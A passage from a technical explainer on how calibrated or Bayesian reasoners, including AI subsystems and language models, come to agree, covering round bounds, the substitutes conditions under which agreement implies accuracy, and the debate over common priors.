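The algorithm assigns the day to the upper point if the event occurs, which lowers that point's bias, and to the lower point if it does not, which raises that point's bias. Each bias therefore moves towards zero and can overshoot by at most 1. Over T days, with a grid spacing of 1/√T, the biases add up to at most √T + 1. Assigning a day to the neighbouring point instead of the one announced changes that day's estimate by at most 1/√T, or √T over all T days. The distance to calibration is therefore at most 2√T + 1. For 10,000 days, the bound is 201, or about 0.02 a day.

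This algorithm takes little computation, but it wastes information. After a party's first message, its estimates depend on the other party's last message and the record of outcomes, but not on its own data for that day. The calibration condition allows a party to use its own data in later rounds but doesn't require it to.

### Why calibrated parties agree

The proof tracks the squared error of the estimates, the average of (estimate − outcome)². In the fault example, B's correction reduces the squared error from 0.24 to 0.15. This reduction of 0.09 is the square of the 0.3 gap between A's message and B's original reply.

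If B is conversation-calibrated, B's reply has a lower mean squared error than the message from A before it, by the square of their disagreement. On the days when A sent v′ and B replied v, the average outcome is v. The average has the lowest mean squared error of any fixed prediction, and predicting v′ instead raises the error by exactly (v − v′)².

If the conversation continues after B's reply, the disagreement was at least ε, so the improvement on that day was at least ε². As long as more than a fraction δ of the days are still going, each round lowers the squared error over all days by more than δε². As in Aaronson's proof, the total change is at most 1, so on at least a fraction 1 − δ of the days, the parties agree to within ε after at most

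1/(δε²)

rounds. This is Aaronson's bound for perfect Bayesians, with recorded outcomes in place of the prior. The exact theorem subtracts a term from δε² to allow for imperfect calibration, and this term shrinks as the number of days grows. Once it is below half of δε², the limit is 2/(δε²).

The party whose estimates match the outcomes keeps its estimate, so the argument doesn't assume that B should move towards A. If faults had occurred on only 40 of the 100 days on which A sent 0.7 and B replied 0.4, B's reply would match the outcomes, and A would have to lower its estimate in round 3.

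The limit depends on both parties being calibrated. Collina and colleagues' algorithm keeps its user calibrated whatever the other party does, but it can't make the other party agree. If A uses the algorithm, B sends 0.6 every day, and faults occur on 30% of days, A will learn to answer 0.3 and the two will keep disagreeing.

### Several quantities, and preferred actions

Two parties often have to agree on more than one number, or only on what to do. Collina and colleagues prove a limit for each case. The table gives the limits that apply once the parties have seen enough days.

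| What each party sends | When the conversation stops | Limit on rounds | For ε = δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | The estimates differ by less than ε | 2/(δε²) | 2,000 |
| Estimates of d quantities | Every pair of estimates differs by less than ε | 2d/(δε²) | 20,000 if d = 10 |
| Its preferred action | Each party considers the other's action within ε of its own choice | 1/(εδ) + 1 | 101 |

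With d quantities, each estimate must be calibrated given the other party's last estimate of the same quantity. Calibration given the whole list of estimates would be a stronger requirement, but the number of possible lists grows exponentially with d. The limit is multiplied by d because the squared errors of d estimates can add up to d.

When the parties send actions, both know a utility function that gives the value of each action for each outcome. Each party privately forecasts the outcome and announces the action that is best according to that forecast. For each pair of actions a′ and a, a party's average forecast must equal the average outcome over the days when it hears a′ and replies with a. With ten possible actions, that makes 100 conditions per round.

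Suppose A recommends keeping an update and B replies that they should remove it, because B expects removal to be better by 0.2. If B is calibrated in this sense, removal really is better by 0.2 on average over the days when this exchange occurs. Each change of action therefore raises the average utility by the expected gain, not its square, so the limit contains 1/ε rather than 1/ε².

The proof doesn't quite match the stopping rule, though. It counts the gain that the latest speaker expects, so it supports a limit of this kind if the conversation stops as soon as that speaker considers the other's last action good enough. Collina and colleagues' rule also requires the previous speaker to accept the new action, judged by its forecast from before it heard that action.

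With this extra requirement, even perfect Bayesians can exceed the limit. Suppose A knows which of five actions is worth 0.5 and recommends it. From this, B learns which of five other actions is worth 0.501 and recommends that one. In A's old forecast, each of those five had a one in five chance of being the valuable one, so A valued B's choice at only about 0.1 and the conversation continues. B's reply then lets A identify an action in a third group that is worth 0.502, which B's old forecast also put at about 0.1. This can go on for hundreds of rounds, each with a gain of 0.001, although the limit for ε = δ = 0.1 is 101.

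The method also extends to more than two parties. One party serves as a hub and is calibrated towards each of the others, and each of the others is calibrated towards the hub. With n parties estimating one quantity, Collina and colleagues' limit is 2n/(δε²) rounds, which is 2 million messages for 1,000 subsystems and ε = δ = 0.1.

### Bayesians as a special case

A Bayesian whose prior is correct, meaning that it matches how often each state arises, is conversation-calibrated without any correction. Whenever it announces v, the expected outcome given everything it knows is v. This holds in every situation in which it hears v′ and replies v, so it also holds on average across them. Over many such days, the observed frequency comes close to v, whatever the other party does.

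The nine-state example shows this. Suppose one of the nine states arises at random each day. A sends 1/3 in states 1 to 6. B replies 1/2 in states 1 to 4, where the event {3,4} occurs half the time, and 0 in states 5 and 6, where it never occurs. When A hears 1/2, it replies 1/3 in states 1 to 3, where the event occurs a third of the time, and 1 in state 4. Every reply is right on average given the message before it, even though A and B disagree for the first three messages in state 1.

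Collina and colleagues use this fact to recover a result about a single conversation. If each day's case is drawn independently from the same prior, conversation length has the same probability distribution every day. So if conversations are short on a fraction 1 − δ of days, the first one is short with probability 1 − δ. Two Bayesians with a correct common prior therefore agree about one quantity after at most 3/(δε²) messages with probability at least 1 − δ, which is Aaronson's result up to a constant factor.

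A conversation-calibrated party can be far from Bayesian. For example, it could ignore its own data and always answer a message with the frequency at which it has seen the event occur after that message.

Unlike Bayesians who share a badly wrong prior, calibrated parties see the outcomes and have to adjust.

### Where the method fails

Calibrated parties need a long series of cases and the outcome of each, whereas Aumann's theorem applies to a single case whose outcome the reasoners never need to learn. Collina and colleagues prove that on the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³) cases are enough. With the constants in their proof, the number is about (24/(δε²))³. For ε = δ = 0.1 that is 14 trillion cases, which would take over 400,000 years at one case a second. For ε = δ = 1/4 it is 3.6 billion.

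This worst-case figure covers any sequence of outcomes and conversations that may run for thousands of rounds. If faults follow a stable pattern, far fewer cases are enough. In the fault example, 100 outcomes are enough to estimate how often faults follow a given message to within about 0.09, so a few thousand days would cover ten ranges of messages for several rounds. For actions, the number of days grows only as 1/(ε²δ²), but it also grows as the fifth power of the number of actions and the cube of the number of quantities.

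A decision that arises only once gives the parties no record to learn from. A subsystem could in principle build its record from unrelated questions, since the cases in a series don't have to resemble one another. But the guarantee would then apply to the series as a whole, which allows disagreement on a fraction δ of the cases, and an important decision might be one of them.

Outcomes may also arrive late or never, whereas the protocol assumes that both parties learn each day's outcome before the next case. If a forecast concerns the next ten years, the record of outcomes stays empty for ten years. Acting on an estimate can hide the outcome too. If a company cancels every update whose estimated risk is above 0.5, nobody finds out whether those updates would have caused faults, so the subsystems can't check their high estimates.

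The theorem holds for any sequence of cases, so it still applies when the environment changes, but its guarantee becomes less useful because it only concerns averages over the whole period. Suppose the first half of a year's updates all cause faults and the second half cause none. Two subsystems that always give a fault probability of 0.5 are perfectly calibrated and always agree, but every one of their forecasts is off by 0.5.

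### Extensions of the method

Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Prediction*, replaced conversation calibration with a stronger condition that makes parties use their own data in every round. Each party has a class of models that it can apply to its data, such as all linear functions of limited size. On the days when it hears v′ and replies v, its squared error must be no higher than that of the best model in the class. They call this condition no conversation swap regret. In the fault example, replying 0.7 after every 0.7 is calibrated. But if the number of complaints helps to predict which of those days had a fault, a linear function of that number will have a lower squared error, so B must use it. If the class includes every constant estimate, the new condition implies the old one, so the parties still agree quickly.

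The same work contains a simpler version for cases drawn independently from a fixed distribution. The parties learn their corrections from past cases with known outcomes, and can then discuss new cases without waiting for the results. The guarantee no longer applies if the distribution changes after training.

Agents can also come to agree when messages travel in only one direction. In *Networked Information Aggregation via Machine Learning*, Kearns, Roth and Ryu (2025) studied a network in which each agent receives predictions from earlier agents, combines them with its own data by regression and passes on a new prediction. The error never rises along a path, and if two neighbouring agents have nearly the same error, their predictions must be close. Since the error can fall only so far, a long path must contain a stretch of agents that nearly agree. According to *Optimal Rates for Agentic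 Networked Information Aggregation* (2026), Bateni and colleagues have adapted this model to yes-or-no questions.

Some models agree without exchanging messages. In *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026) bounded the expected squared difference between two models trained separately on independent samples. They compared both models with the average of the two. The average's squared error is lower than the mean of the two models' squared errors by exactly a quarter of the models' mean squared difference. So if averaging would hardly improve the predictions, the two models must already be close. Eaton and colleagues use this to show that disagreement shrinks towards zero for four common training methods, for example as gradient boosting runs for more steps. The result covers disagreement caused by different training samples, but not disagreement caused by different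 evidence about the case at hand.

All of these results assume that the parties want to predict well. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, considered a user who consults several AI systems whose aims differ from hers. They prove that if some weighted combination of the systems' aims is close to her own, then under certain further conditions, competition between the systems gives her nearly the same result as a single system that shared her aims. Such a combination might exist if, for example, several medical programs each favoured a different company's drugs but all also aimed to help the patient recover. However, this result again assumes a known prior and Bayesian reasoning, which the calibration approach had made unnecessary.

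### A test on language models

Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, applied conversation calibration to language models, whose stated probabilities often have two faults. They can be too extreme or too mild, and they can lean towards whatever the previous speaker said. Shi and colleagues model a report with both faults as

report = 1/2 + c × (own estimate − 1/2) + λ × (previous message − 1/2).

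Here c above 1 means overconfidence, and λ measures the pull of the previous message.

Suppose c = 1 and λ = 0.5. B reports 0.55 both when A sends 0.8 and B's own estimate is 0.4, and when A sends 0.2 and B's own estimate is 0.7. A correction based only on B's report must treat these cases the same, and if they are equally common, 0.55 is calibrated overall. A correction that also uses A's message can recover 0.4 and 0.7. In both cases this moves B further from A at first, but it gives A an estimate it can safely learn from.

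Shi and colleagues tested such corrections on 6-by-6 mazes. Two copies of a language model each saw half of the cells and took turns over four rounds to choose the next move. The models were GPT-5 and three smaller OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini. A small neural network learned the corrections from 100 mazes with known solutions, and the test used 30 others, with ten attempts at each.

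Without correction, sending probabilities worked slightly better than sending only the preferred move for GPT-4.1-mini, and no better for the other three models. With correction, the average share of mazes solved after four rounds at least doubled for every model, and the calibration error fell.

Part of this gain arose because the route always ran from the top left of the maze to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. A crude rule replaced the model's probabilities with 50% for down and 50% for right whenever the model favoured up or left. For GPT-5.4-nano, this rule did about as well as the trained correction. For GPT-5, the trained correction did slightly better, so it had learned more than which moves are common.

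Even the corrected models solved far fewer mazes than small neural networks trained specifically on the task. Shi and colleagues suggest that the language models may not reason reliably about the probabilities they receive. They also point out that a correction can't add information missing from the original report.

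## Whether the estimate agreed on is accurate

Collina and colleagues proved that calibrated parties who talk until they agree end with a lower squared error than either started with. But the final estimate can still be far worse than the one they would reach by pooling their data. Suppose A holds a random bit x, B holds a random bit y, and they must estimate the probability that the bits differ. Whatever x is, y differs from it half the time, so A says 1/2, and B says 1/2 for the same reason. They agree at once, and repeating their estimates teaches them nothing. If they shared their bits, both would know the answer.

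A and B are perfect Bayesians who agree without having combined their evidence, like the dice players who both think a match unlikely. They are also conversation-calibrated, since the bits differ half the time over many such cases.

Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, looked for a condition that rules out agreement on an inaccurate estimate. They measure a reasoner's inaccuracy by the mean squared difference between its estimate and the pooled estimate, which is what a Bayesian would believe after seeing both reasoners' evidence. In the two-bit example the pooled estimate is always 0 or 1 and both reasoners say 1/2, so the mean squared difference is 1/4, the largest possible for a Bayesian.

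### Substitutes and complements

The value of a piece of evidence is how much it lowers the mean squared error of a Bayesian's estimate. In the two-bit example, A's bit has no value to an observer with no other evidence, whose error stays at 1/4. It has a value of 1/4 to B, who already has y, because it lowers B's error to 0.

Two pieces of evidence are complements if each is worth more to someone who already has the other, and substitutes if each is worth the same or less. For example, if A and B read the same sensor, A's reading is worthless to B.

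| Example | Value of A's evidence to an observer with no evidence | Value of A's evidence to B |
|---|---|---|
| Two random bits | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both read the same sensor, which always gives the answer | 0.25 | 0 |
| Two linked bits and a shared coin | 0.16 | 0.09 |

Frongillo and colleagues use the example in the last row to show that this simple definition of substitutes is not enough. A and B both see a coin toss, and each also sees a bit of its own. After heads, the bits match 90% of the time, and after tails they differ 90% of the time. A and B again estimate the probability that the bits differ. Both say 10% after heads and 90% after tails, so they always agree exactly but are never certain, although their two bits together would give the answer.

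The example passes the test because most of the value lies in the coin, which both have seen. Once they take the coin into account, only two bits remain, and these are useful only together. Frongillo and colleagues therefore require the inequality to hold at every stage a conversation could reach. Each announcement rules out some of A's possible evidence or some of B's, so the announcements always leave a set S of possibilities for A and a set T of possibilities for B. Their condition, "rectangle substitutes", is that for every S and T, A's exact evidence is worth no more to B than to an observer who knows only S and T.

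### Why substitutes are enough

Suppose the condition holds and A announces that its estimate is exactly 0.3. An observer now knows that A's evidence is one of the pieces that lead to 0.3. Learning which piece it is would not change the observer's estimate, so A's exact evidence has no further value to the observer. By the condition, it has no further value to B either, so B's estimate after the announcement is already the pooled estimate.

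Rounding reduces accuracy only slightly. If A rounds its estimate to the nearest hundredth, it can send the result in seven bits, and any two pieces of evidence consistent with that announcement lead to estimates within 0.01 of each other. Learning A's exact evidence would then reduce the observer's expected squared error by at most 0.01², and B's by no more than that, so B's estimate is typically within 0.01 of the pooled estimate.

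Frongillo and colleagues' main theorem is more general, because it covers any conversation that ends in agreement, whatever the messages were. If the mean squared difference between A's and B's final estimates is D, then the mean squared difference between either one and the pooled estimate is at most

6 × D^(1/3).

(They write this as 10ε^(1/3), where ε is a quarter of D.) The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into N narrow bands. If A's and B's estimates are close, they nearly always fall in the same band, so B can already guess A's band, and learning it would barely change B's estimate. Within one band A's estimate hardly varies, so by the condition the rest of A's evidence is worth at most 4/N² to B. Using more bands reduces this last error but makes the two estimates more likely to fall on opposite sides of a boundary, which adds an error of up to 2N√D. Choosing N to balance the two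 errors gives the formula.

The guarantee is weak unless the reasoners agree very closely. A Bayesian's mean squared difference from the pooled estimate is never more than 1/4, so the formula rules out nothing until A and B are typically within about 0.008 of each other. To guarantee that each is typically within 0.1 of the pooled estimate, A and B must typically be within about 0.00007 of each other. When the evidence is known to meet the condition, a single precise announcement is a much easier way to be accurate.

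The condition also makes agreement stable. Once two reasoners agree, the mean squared difference between their estimates stays small for the rest of the conversation. The condition need not hold exactly, because if the inequality fails by at most δ on average, however the conversation divides up the cases, the limit on the error rises by only δ. In the two-bit example δ is 1/4, so the limit doesn't rule out any size of error.

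Squared difference is a poor measure of disagreement about rare disasters. If A gives a catastrophe a probability of 1 in 10 billion and B gives it 1 in 100, their squared difference is only 0.0001. Frongillo and colleagues extended both Aaronson's protocol and their own theorem to other measures, including KL divergence, under which this disagreement is large. The number of bits needed for agreement still doesn't depend on the amount of data, and agreement still implies accuracy if the evidence meets the substitutes condition under the new measure.

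### Many reasoners with weak evidence

Kong and Schoenebeck (2022), in *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets*, independently proved a similar result for any number of reasoners. Their definition of substitutes is narrower because it requires the reasoners' evidence to be independent once the outcome is fixed. Two medical tests fit if an error by one doesn't change the chance of an error by the other, both among patients with the disease and among healthy patients. They define complements as evidence that is independent before anyone knows the outcome, like the two random bits.

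They measure the value of evidence in bits of information about the outcome, where a yes-or-no question contains at most one bit of uncertainty. Suppose that n reasoners have talked until each one's private evidence is worth at most ε bits to an observer who has heard the whole conversation. Then all the private evidence together is worth at most nε bits to that observer.

The proof has two steps. First, if the reasoners' pieces of evidence are substitutes, one piece never makes another more valuable, so their separate values add up to at least the value of all the evidence together. Second, this remains true after each announcement, because an announcement depends only on the speaker's evidence and what everyone has already heard, so the remaining evidence is still independent given the outcome.

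The factor n matters for an AI system with many subsystems. Suppose that 1,000 subsystems each have a sensor that correctly reports whether there is a fault 52% of the time, with independent errors, and that faults occur in half of all cases. Every subsystem's estimate is then 0.48 or 0.52. If the subsystems stop communicating once their estimates are within 0.05 of each other, they stop before exchanging any information. But a majority vote of the 1,000 sensors would be right about 90% of the time. Each sensor provides only about 0.00115 bits of information, but 1,000 times that is more than the 1 bit of uncertainty about whether there is a fault, so the loss is consistent with Kong and Schoenebeck's bound.

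The remedy takes little communication because the evidence consists of substitutes. If every subsystem announces its estimate once, precisely enough to distinguish 0.48 from 0.52, each listener can count the votes. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that when the evidence consists of substitutes, one round of exact estimates always combines all of it.

Kong and Schoenebeck also show that the kind of evidence affects when reasoners reveal it, if they earn a reward for each improvement to a shared forecast, as traders do in a prediction market. If the reward follows the logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome, a reasoner's expected reward equals the number of bits of information about the outcome that it adds to what is already public. In the two-bit example, whoever reveals its bit first earns nothing, since the forecast stays at 1/2, and whoever goes second earns the full bit. They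 give a new proof of a 2010 result by Chen and colleagues that reasoners do best to reveal substitutes as early as possible and complements as late as possible. A developer who rewards subsystems in this way therefore gives them a reason to hold evidence back when it is complementary, which is when the others need it most.

### Matching a model trained on all the data

Conversation often leads to an accurate estimate even when the evidence fails the substitutes condition. Suppose a fault is present (s = 1) or absent (s = 0) with equal probability, and electrical interference is independently present (n = 1) or absent (n = 0) with equal probability. A's meter shows the sum s + n, and B measures only n. B's measurement doesn't help predict the fault on its own, but it does when combined with A's, because half the time A's meter shows 1 and A cannot tell a fault from interference. The evidence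 therefore fails the substitutes condition. But when A announces a probability of 1/2, B can infer that the meter shows 1, subtract n and announce whether there is a fault.

*Collaborative Prediction* explains why this conversation succeeds. Collina and colleagues compare the agreed estimate with the best model in a chosen class of models that can use both parties' data. They require the class to satisfy weak learning, meaning that whenever some model of the joint data predicts better than a constant, some model of A's data alone or B's data alone also does, even if only slightly.

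Linear functions meet this requirement. A linear function, suitably scaled, predicts better than a constant exactly when its covariance with the outcome is nonzero. The covariance of a weighted sum of A's and B's data with the outcome is the weighted sum of their separate covariances, so if it is nonzero, at least one of the separate covariances must be too. Collina and colleagues extend this, under some conditions on the functions, to classes of models that add a function of A's data to a function of B's.

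To see why weak learning suffices, take all the cases in which the parties agreed on an estimate v. Because the parties are calibrated, v is the average outcome in those cases. Suppose some linear function of the joint data predicted these cases better than v. Then, by weak learning, a linear function of A's data alone or of B's alone would also predict them better. But no conversation swap regret, the condition on the parties, means that each uses its own data at least as well as the best linear function in such cases. So no linear function of the joint data can predict better than v. In the full proof, this holds only approximately, and perhaps only at some earlier round, but this is enough because the parties' squared error never rises after that round.

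As the number of cases and the length of the conversations grow, the parties' average squared error therefore falls to that of the best linear model of all the data, although neither sees the other's data. The same argument shows that once Bayesians with a correct common prior agree in a single conversation, their expected squared error is at most about that of the best linear function of their joint data. This holds for any prior, and Collina and colleagues know of no earlier result of this kind without an assumption about the prior.

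The result also holds for the two random bits, but it is vacuous there because no sum of a function of x and a function of y predicts whether the bits differ better than the constant 1/2. A class that contained products of x and y would include a perfect model, but it would fail the weak-learning requirement. Collina and colleagues also proved that for any class that fails this requirement, there are cases in which the parties' predictions pass every test against their own data but are less accurate than a joint model.

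Replies are necessary too. When A's meter shows 1, both parties' opening estimates are 1/2 whether or not there is a fault, so no rule for combining those estimates could determine whether there is one. Collina and colleagues prove that this can happen even when the best models for A's data, for B's data and for both are all linear. They also cite a 2024 theorem by Peng, Garg and Kleinberg that any rule for combining a human's and a model's fixed predictions must sometimes do worse than the worse of the two, unless it always follows the same predictor.

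### Problems that a short conversation would solve

Agreement can also be uninformative when the parties announce choices instead of probabilities. In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi and colleagues study reasoners who repeatedly announce the action they expect to be best. An observer, Charlie, then acts. They measure a problem's difficulty by its communication complexity, C, the smallest number of bits with which any protocol could let Charlie act as well as someone who saw all the data.

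One of their examples generalises the two random bits. A and B each hold a random number from 0 to 15, and Charlie must name the remainder when the sum is divided by 16. A correct answer earns a reward of exactly 1 if it is 0, and slightly less than 1 otherwise. A and B each know only their own number, so each considers all 16 answers equally likely and announces 0 for its slightly higher reward. They never change their minds, and Charlie is right one time in 16, although A and B could have sent Charlie both numbers in eight bits.

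In general, the reward from an agreed action in a C-bit problem can be as low as about 2^(−C/2) of what perfect play would earn. Bedaywi and colleagues also prove that it can't be lower if no reward is negative and the agreement is lasting, meaning that no further announcement could change anybody's mind. Lasting agreement therefore earns at least half of the best possible reward in a two-bit problem, but the guarantee drops to about a thousandth in a 20-bit problem.

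The proof compares the agreed action with the best protocol. A protocol of C bits sorts the cases into at most 2^C groups, each defined by a range of A's data and a range of B's, and assigns one action to each group. Let U be the agreed action's expected reward over all cases. For each group, let r be the part of U that comes from cases where A's data is in the group's range, and let c be the part that comes from cases where B's data is in the group's range. A prefers the agreed action whatever data it has, so the protocol's reward from the group is at most r. The same argument for B shows that this reward is at most c, so it is also at most √(rc). The groups don't overlap and together cover every case, so the products rc add up to U². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the protocol's total reward is at most U times the square root of the number of groups, which is at most U × 2^(C/2). The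 guarantee is even lower with more than two reasoners.

Reaching lasting agreement can take a very long time. Suppose A and B hold numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are either equal or differ by 1, and Charlie must say whether they are equal. Each equal pair is 1.5 times as likely as each unequal pair. If A holds 500, B holds 499, 500 or 501 with relative probabilities 1, 1.5 and 1, so A thinks the numbers are equal with probability 3/7 and announces "different". Only a reasoner holding 1 or 1,000 would announce "equal".

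When both reasoners announce "different", they learn only that neither holds 1 or 1,000. The next round rules out 2 and 999, and so on. Reasoners with numbers near 500 agree on "different" for almost 500 rounds, although the numbers are equal in three cases out of seven. Announcing probabilities would not help, because every number away from the ends gives the same 3/7 probability that the numbers are equal. But if each reasoner sends one bit to indicate whether its number is odd or even, Charlie knows whether the numbers are equal.

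Aaronson's bound still holds here. The reasoners do agree almost at once in nearly every state, but their agreement is neither lasting nor accurate.

Bedaywi and colleagues also show that if a problem meets the weak-learning requirement, in a version for actions, then for any target short of the maximum reward there is a protocol whose length does not depend on the amount of data. They therefore assume only that a short protocol exists. If one with C bits earns an expected reward of α, their algorithm finds a protocol that earns at least α − δ, with a number of bits of order

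2^C × min(m, 2^C) / δ²,

where m is the number of possible actions.

In this protocol, the algorithm chooses some sets of possible observations, and each reasoner reports which of them contain its own observation instead of sending an opinion. The algorithm chooses the sets so that Charlie can ignore the finer details and still estimate the average reward of each action almost correctly for every large group of cases. Bedaywi and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, any efficient algorithm that always finds perfect protocols needs a number of bits that grows exponentially with C.

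This result is hard to use in practice. The algorithm needs the joint probability of every pair of observations, and its running time grows with the number of possible observations, so it can only run if that number is small enough to list. Even with a billion possible observations, a reasoner can send the one it made in 30 bits. The algorithm's worst-case bound for a two-bit problem with two actions and δ = 0.1 is 800 bits, up to a constant factor, so the reasoners might as well send each other their observations. The algorithm may need far fewer bits than this bound, but Bedaywi and colleagues report no experiments that would show this.

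### Whether to send estimates or evidence

What subsystems should send each other depends on how their evidence fits together. Estimates are enough if the subsystems are like independent witnesses to the same fact and each announces its estimate precisely at least once. They are also enough if the answer is close to a sum of what each subsystem knows, as with the meter and the interference, but then the subsystems need to reply to each other.

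Subsystems can agree on an inaccurate estimate when the meaning of a fact held by one depends on a fact held by the other. Suppose an update may write dates in either of two formats, and the main customer's software can read only one of them. A knows from the server logs which format the update uses, and B knows from the customer's records which one the software reads. If all four combinations are equally likely, both subsystems give a fault a probability of 1/2 before every update, so they always agree. To predict whether a fault will occur, they need to tell each other the formats, which takes one bit each and doesn't require sending the logs or records.

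The subsystems can agree on an estimate even when it leaves out relevant information. A developer can check for this by pooling the data for a sample of past cases, training one model on all of it, and comparing its errors with those of the agreed estimates. If the pooled model is clearly better, the subsystems' estimates are leaving out useful information. If it is no better, they may still be leaving some out, because the pooled model may have missed the relevant combination of facts. The test is impossible if no single model can read both kinds of data, as with a diagnostic program and a doctor who notices a patient's mood. The doctor can still tell the program specific facts, such as that the patient seems confused, if the developer has given the program a way to use them.

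## What happens when priors differ

Two reasoners with different priors can still disagree after sharing all their evidence. Suppose subsystem A starts with a probability of 0.3 that an update caused a fault, and subsystem B starts with 0.6. Both then read the same log entry, which is twice as likely to appear if the update caused the fault as if it didn't. Bayesian updating takes A to 0.46 and B to 0.75. Neither has evidence that the other lacks, so their remaining disagreement comes from their priors.

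### The dispute over the common prior

Aumann and the game theorist John Harsanyi held that rational reasoners must have the same prior. Cowen and Hanson (2004) argue for this in *Are Disagreements Honest?* with the example of jurors. If two jurors know the same facts and still give different probabilities of guilt, some personal trait unrelated to the crime must explain the difference. Neither juror usually has good reason to think their own trait is the better guide.

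One argument for limiting which priors count as rational is that evidence rarely settles a question completely, so if every prior were rational, almost every belief would be too. Anyone who calls some beliefs irrational must therefore rule out some priors. This argument doesn't show that only one prior is acceptable.

Morris (1995) asked why economists accept that people have personal preferences but not that they have personal probabilities. The standard theory of rational choice, due to the statistician Leonard Savage, derives both separately for each person. It uses a person's choices to infer a utility function, which measures how much they value each outcome, and a set of probabilities.

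Cowen and Hanson mention the possible reply that choices alone cannot separate differences in priors from differences in taste. Suppose someone will pay at most 25p for a ticket that pays £1 if it rains. They may think the chance of rain is 25%, or they may think it is 50% and value a pound a third as much in wet weather as in dry. Economists could therefore give everyone the same prior and describe all the differences as differences in taste. But the common prior would then be only a convention, and people who share it may still offer each other different odds.

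The economist Faruk Gul raised another objection in 1998. In many models, the reasoners never actually held the prior, because they were never without evidence. They have only their present beliefs, and the prior is a mathematical construction. Saying that they share a prior is therefore a claim about what they would have believed with no evidence, and Gul saw no reason to assume that they would have agreed.

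### Where a difference in priors comes from

Many people take a position between these extremes. They expect the parts of one person's mind to share a prior, and the person to keep that prior through life, but they allow different people to have different priors. Cowen and Hanson argue that this position is hard to defend. If a person's earlier and later selves must share a prior because one directly causes the other, then parents and children must share one for the same reason, and so must all humans, since they have common ancestors.

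Priors might differ from conception onwards. Genes would then have to carry the difference, but people can hold separate opinions on far more topics than there are bits in human DNA. Cowen and Hanson think a few inherited attitudes could still explain most disagreements, especially the belief that one reasons better than other people. Mood, or the way someone first hears about a topic, pushes people towards different opinions, and their belief that they reason better stops them from giving way.

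They object that such a prior depends on who holds it. John thinks he reasons better than Mary, but accepts that if he had been Mary, he would have thought the opposite. How well each of them reasons should depend on facts such as education and experience, not on which of them John happens to be.

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, turned the question of origins into a formal condition. In a standard model, every reasoner's prior is common knowledge, so nobody can assign a probability to having received a different one. Hanson gives each reasoner a pre-prior q, which covers both the state of the world and the priors that each reasoner might have received. A reasoner A is pre-rational if, for every event E,

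q(E | A's prior is p and B's prior is r) = p(E).

A's prior must be the result of starting with A's pre-prior and learning which priors A and B received. A and B can have different pre-priors.

Hanson's example is two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is open, meaning infinite. Suppose A's prior probability that it is open is 0.8, B's is 0.4, and a fair coin decided which prior each received. If A thinks the coin had nothing to do with the universe, A must give "open" the same probability whichever way the coin landed. But pre-rationality requires A to give it 0.8 for one outcome and 0.4 for the other, which is a contradiction. To keep different priors and remain pre-rational, the astronomers must believe the coin was linked to the size of the universe.

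| | Chance that the coin gave A the prior of 0.8, if the universe is open | The same chance, if it is closed |
|---|---|---|
| A must believe | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| B must believe | 1/3 | 3/4 |

Each astronomer must think the coin tended to give them the better prior, so they also disagree about how the coin works. This is the "origin dispute" in the title of "Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes". Genes are similar to the coin. If a gene for optimism exists, Mendel's rules give two siblings the same chance of inheriting it, whether or not optimism is justified. Siblings who accept these rules cannot let the gene make their priors differ.

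The same reasoning applies to two subsystems whose priors differ only because a developer's program used different random numbers to set them up. If both know this and are pre-rational, neither can justify keeping its own prior as the more accurate one.

*Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* has received little attention. Hanson reports in the blog post *Rationality Requires Common Priors* that journals rejected the paper eight times before one published it, and that it had 17 citations twelve years later. The forum post *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* describes the argument as "not clearly right" but worth careful consideration.

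Hanson's condition requires only that a reasoner's beliefs about the world fit its beliefs about where those beliefs came from. One objection is that every justification has to stop somewhere. A reasoner who gives up a prior because an arbitrary process produced it must judge that process with another prior, which also has a history. But the condition doesn't require an endless chain of justified priors.

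A reasoner can also satisfy the condition by changing its view of where its prior came from and keeping the prior itself. An astronomer might say that their prior came from an excellent teacher, which is more plausible than saying that it came from a coin flip correlated with the size of the universe. Hanson responds to a similar case by arguing that people who learn more from their surroundings than others have different information, which a model should represent in their partitions. The condition is therefore strongest where everyone accepts that the difference in priors had a random cause.

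### Bets as a test of a common prior

Gul's objection is weaker if present beliefs can show whether a common prior exists, and bets provide such a test. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved in 1982 that traders with a common prior will not trade on private information alone if they have already made every mutually beneficial trade available without it and it is common knowledge that they all accept the new trade.

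For a simple bet between two reasoners, the proof is the same as Aumann's. Let X be the amount that B will pay A, which is negative in states where A pays B. Let M be the smallest set of states that both commonly know to contain the true state. If it is common knowledge that A expects to gain, the average of X is positive in each of A's cells within M, so it is positive over M. If it is also common knowledge that B expects to gain, the average of X over M must be negative, which is a contradiction.

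The nine-state example shows why two people may not trade even when each knows that the other expects to gain. In state 1, A gives the event a probability of 1/3 and B gives it 1/2. Suppose that A offers B a ticket for 0.40 that pays 1 if the event occurs. Both expect to gain, and both know that the other does. But a sale needs both to accept. If A's cell were {4,5,6}, B would buy only in state 4, where the event occurs and A would lose, so A would refuse to sell. B can therefore work out that if A does sell, the state is 1, 2 or 3. The ticket is then worth only 1/3 to B, which is less than the price, so B refuses it.

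Reasoners with different priors can both expect to gain from a bet, and this can be common knowledge. Suppose A's prior for an event is 0.3, B's is 0.6, and neither has any evidence. If A sells B a ticket for 0.45 that pays 1 if the event occurs, each expects to gain 0.15.

The economists Dov Samet (1998) and Yossi Feinberg (2000) proved converse results. When the set of states is finite and no common prior could have produced the reasoners' present posteriors, there is a bet that all of them expect to gain from in every state. Feinberg extended the result to many infinite sets of states. A common prior can therefore be defined without reference to an earlier time, although the results do not show that rational reasoners must have one.

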